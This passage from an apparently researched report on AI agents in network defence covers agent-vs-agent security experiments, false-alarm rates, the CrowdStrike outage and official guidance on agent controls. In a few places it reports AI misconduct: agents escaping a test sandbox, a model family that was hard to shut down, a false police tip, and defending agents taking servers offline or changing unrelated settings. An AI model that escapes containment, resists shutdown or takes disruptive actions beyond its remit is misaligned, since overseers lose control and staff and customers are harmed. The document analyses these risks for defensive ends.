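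An emergency key is useless if it is kept in a safe behind a door that opens only with a working login, or if it stopped working a year ago and nobody tested it. Any use of the key should alert several people, because it opens almost everything.

Companies should practise replacing their ordinary credentials too. SANS reports that the response to an agent attack on an AI company in July 2026 included replacing every credential and rebuilding a third of the company's systems. SANS asks security teams how long it would take them to replace every credential and when they last did it "for real rather than on paper".

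### Experiments with defending agents

All of these designs can work with fixed rules. A more ambitious design would let AI agents choose the defensive steps themselves. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, based on joint work with the NCSC, lists automated response as one of three uses of AI for defenders, along with strengthening systems and finding intrusions.

In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) tested attack and defence together in 23 matches between two teams of agents, which gave 46 team results. Each match lasted 15 minutes, and the teams received identical vulnerable computers. Each team had one agent attacking the other team's computer and one defending its own. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.

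| Outcome | Teams | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker got into the other computer | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defender patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defender patched a flaw and services stayed fully available | 11 | 23.9% |
| As above, and no attacker got in | 7 | 15.2% |

The 54.3% is the share of teams that fixed at least one flaw. On that measure, defenders did significantly better than attackers, but their lead disappeared once they also had to keep their services running. Of the 25 teams that patched something, 14 failed to keep their services fully available. Defending agents frequently changed settings unrelated to the flaw, the sort of mistake Chismon worries about.

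The stricter results don't prove that attackers and defenders are equal, because the sample is small. By the strictest measure, the true gap could range from a defender advantage of about 4 percentage points to an attacker advantage of 30. People also had to redirect the agents at times, and the model is now old.

Six months later, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) reported in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* that defending agents had cut an attacking agent's success to between 0 and 55% on larger simulated networks. The attacker always used Claude Opus 4.6, and the defender used either the same model or a smaller one called alias2-mini.

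| Network | Defence | Attacker's result undefended | Attacker's result defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | Agent on one machine | 6 of 6 targets | 4 of 6 |
| 6 machines | Agents on all machines, or one central agent | 6 of 6 targets | 0 |
| 30 machines | Agent on one machine | 20 of 30 targets | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| 30 machines | Agents on all machines, or one central agent | 20 of 30 targets | 0 |
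| Company | Opus 4.6 | 11 of 13 machines | 6 of 13 |
| Company | alias2-mini | 11 of 13 machines | 11 of 13 |
| Two organisations | Either model | 16 machines | 0 |

The headline range of 0 to 55% understates how much of its success the attacker kept against defenders. The 55% comes from dividing the 6 machines it compromised despite the defence by the 11 it compromised without a defender. Calculated the same way, the attacker kept 67% of its success against a single defender on the small network, 90 to 105% on the 30-machine network, and 100% against the smaller model on the company network.

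Some of the zeros are doubtful too. On the 30-machine network, the defending agents stopped the attacker by making every server unreachable, which at a real company would also have shut out staff and customers. This defense would count as a failure under the stricter standard in Balassone and colleagues' contest.

On the company and two-organisation networks, the defender also had administrator access to everything and started 30 minutes before the attacker. Real defenders know their own networks, but they rarely know when an attack will begin.

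The two-organisation network gave the most encouraging result. The Opus defender detected the attack after 32 minutes and had contained it after 48, with no machines lost. The smaller model's own rules were largely aimed at the wrong places, but it lost no machines either, mostly because strong passwords and other existing protections kept the attacker out.

On the company network, alias2-mini detected the attacker in about 20 minutes, while the Opus defender needed about two hours. Yet the smaller model lost as many machines as if nobody had been defending, because it didn't change the stolen passwords, and in the fourth hour it locked itself out of its own computer. Opus had already changed many passwords before it detected the attacker. It still lost, but the attack took just over 12 hours instead of four. A defending agent that can't win might still be useful if it delays the attacker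 until people arrive. Each model was run only once, so the length of the delay could easily have been different.

Both studies come partly from Alias Robotics, a Spanish company that makes the software framework the agents ran on. Some of the second study's researchers work for CYBER RANGES, which sells simulated networks. Mayoral-Vilches (2026) uses the two studies in *Certifying Ghosts* to argue that "human-paced security is finished", although he wants people to work with the agents rather than hand everything over to them. He cites the contest as evidence that defending agents "out-patch attackers", which is true only on the contest's most lenient measure. Both papers report their less flattering results in full, and the case for caution here is based on their data.

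### A hundred wrong lockouts for every right one

Even very accurate detection software will make many mistakes if real intrusions are rare. Suppose a large online service has one million sessions a day, and one belongs to an intruder. Its software catches the intruder but also raises a false alarm on 0.01% of the other sessions. If the software locks out every user it flags, it will lock out about 100 legitimate users along with the intruder, so only about 1% of its lockouts will be correct.

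By the earlier formula, the software should act at once only if the harm it prevents is more than 100 times the harm done by one mistake. Ending sessions easily meets this condition, since the 100 people affected by false alarms lose only a minute each. A mistake does much more harm if the software disables the account until an analyst has reviewed it. At 20 minutes per review, 100 false alarms a day would take over 33 hours of analysts' time, more than four people's full-time work, and the locked-out users would have to wait for their reviews.

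The service could limit automatic lockouts to the 1% of sessions with administrator rights. This would reduce the false alarms to about one a day, but the software would no longer stop an intruder using an ordinary account.

Decoys also make alarms more reliable. A company can plant credentials that no employee or program has any reason to use, so almost any attempt to use one is suspicious. An agent that tries everything it finds is especially likely to use one. A badly configured inventory program might too, but such mistakes are rare enough to make decoys a good trigger for automatic containment. SANS reports that the company attacked in July 2026 said it should have had decoys.

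False alarms also tend to come in groups. If a company changes its internet provider over a weekend, 5,000 employees may seem to log in from a new city on Monday morning. A cap on automatic lockouts per hour would limit how many of them are wrongly locked out. Because the cap would also weaken the defence during a real attack on many accounts, the system should call in a person as soon as it reaches the cap.

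An attacker may deliberately trigger automatic account lockouts, either to disrupt the company or to stop its security analysts from responding to the attack. A company can reduce this risk by exempting a few responders from automatic lockout, giving them stronger credentials to compensate, and keeping its recovery keys offline.

A defensive agent can become a threat if an intruder takes control of it. In the 30-machine experiment, the central Opus defender cost $1.31 to run and stopped every attack on the targets, but it had full administrator access to every machine, so no other program on the network would be more useful to an intruder. The company could let such an agent isolate machines and disable accounts, but not delete data, create accounts or change its own limits. An intruder who controlled it could still cause an outage, but the company could recover from that.

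### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

Defensive software can also cause an outage without an attacker. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers that used its security software, and the computers crashed. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and many hospitals postponed appointments and operations.

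The update was meant to help the software recognise new kinds of attack, so CrowdStrike had good reason to distribute it fast. The company withdrew it after 78 minutes, but by then many machines could no longer start normally and receive a correction. Repairing one machine was simple and usually meant deleting a single file, but staff often had to do this by hand at each computer, which made the update very hard to reverse on millions of machines.

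If CrowdStrike had sent the update to a random 1% of those machines first and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The company has since introduced staged releases for this type of update and given customers more control over when they receive it. But when a new attack is already spreading, staged releases leave the customers in the last group unprotected for longer.

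The outage suggests treating a defensive action differently from a change to the rules that trigger it. Software can isolate one suspicious laptop within a second. A new rule that might isolate every laptop in the company should go to a few machines first, and a person should be able to stop it before it reaches the rest.

### What official guidance recommends

Official bodies agree on most of the basic controls for AI agents, but their guidance is at different stages. NIST is still partly asking questions, as in the concept paper on agent identity by Booth, Fisher and colleagues. Its draft profile on AI and cybersecurity, published in December 2025, has three focus areas: Secure (protecting AI systems), Defend (using AI for defence) and Thwart (resisting attacks that use AI). Darktrace, a security company, stresses that organisations have to address all three together.

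CISA and its Australian, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts have issued joint guidance. Steelwise's *What NCSC said this month* summarises it as eight practices, beginning with least privilege for the shortest possible time. The agencies are concerned that "actions occur faster than humans can review them".

In May, the NCSC's *Thinking carefully before adopting agentic AI* (2026) told organisations to master the basics before attempting anything more ambitious. The agency published more detailed guidance in August, mainly for organisations that build environments where agents have a lot of autonomy. According to DIGIT, a central recommendation is to decide first how much autonomy an agent needs, since some agents only have to make suggestions. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* reports that the agency also wants an emergency shutdown, managed access, human oversight, carefully designed prompts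 and logs of what agents do. Mascellino's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports that the agency particularly emphasises sandboxing, or confining an agent to an isolated environment.

Most of this advice concerns a company's own agents. NCSC officials sound less united on agents that defend networks. Computer Weekly reports that Peter Haigh, the agency's deputy chief technology officer, envisages agents for the Cyber Shield project that find weaknesses and defend against them without necessarily needing human intervention. According to Martin, Chismon thinks such defence cannot yet be relied on and that making it safe is still an unsolved problem. He suggests starting with low-risk jobs, such as summarising threat reports for human analysts. The two views are compatible if Haigh is describing the goal and Chismon is describing the current state of the technology.

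There is some evidence for or against most of the main recommendations, but little of it comes from controlled tests.

| Recommendation | Supporters include | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal access for a limited time | CISA and its partners | Long use with people and ordinary programs, much less with agents |
| A separate identity for each agent | NIST staff | Mostly surveys |
| Sandboxing | NCSC | OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment in July 2026 |
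| Careful instructions | NCSC | Claude sent a false police tip that its instructions hadn't ruled out |
| Human oversight | NCSC | Testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment |
| Emergency shutdown | NCSC | OpenAI took ten days to shut down every copy of one model family |
| Automatic containment | FBI | Worked in some simulations, sometimes by making services unavailable |

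The failures in the table are a good reason not to rely on any single measure, especially one that nobody in the organisation has tested. They don't make the measures useless, because OpenAI had deliberately reduced its agents' safeguards and most businesses run less capable agents.

Companies can do some of this testing themselves. MalwareTech recommends exercises in which hired testers start with access to an employee's computer or login, as if an intruder had already got in. The exercise shows whether the company's barriers and automatic rules stop the testers before the security team has to step in. The company could also test its emergency shutdown by revoking one unimportant agent's access and timing how long the agent's last token keeps working.
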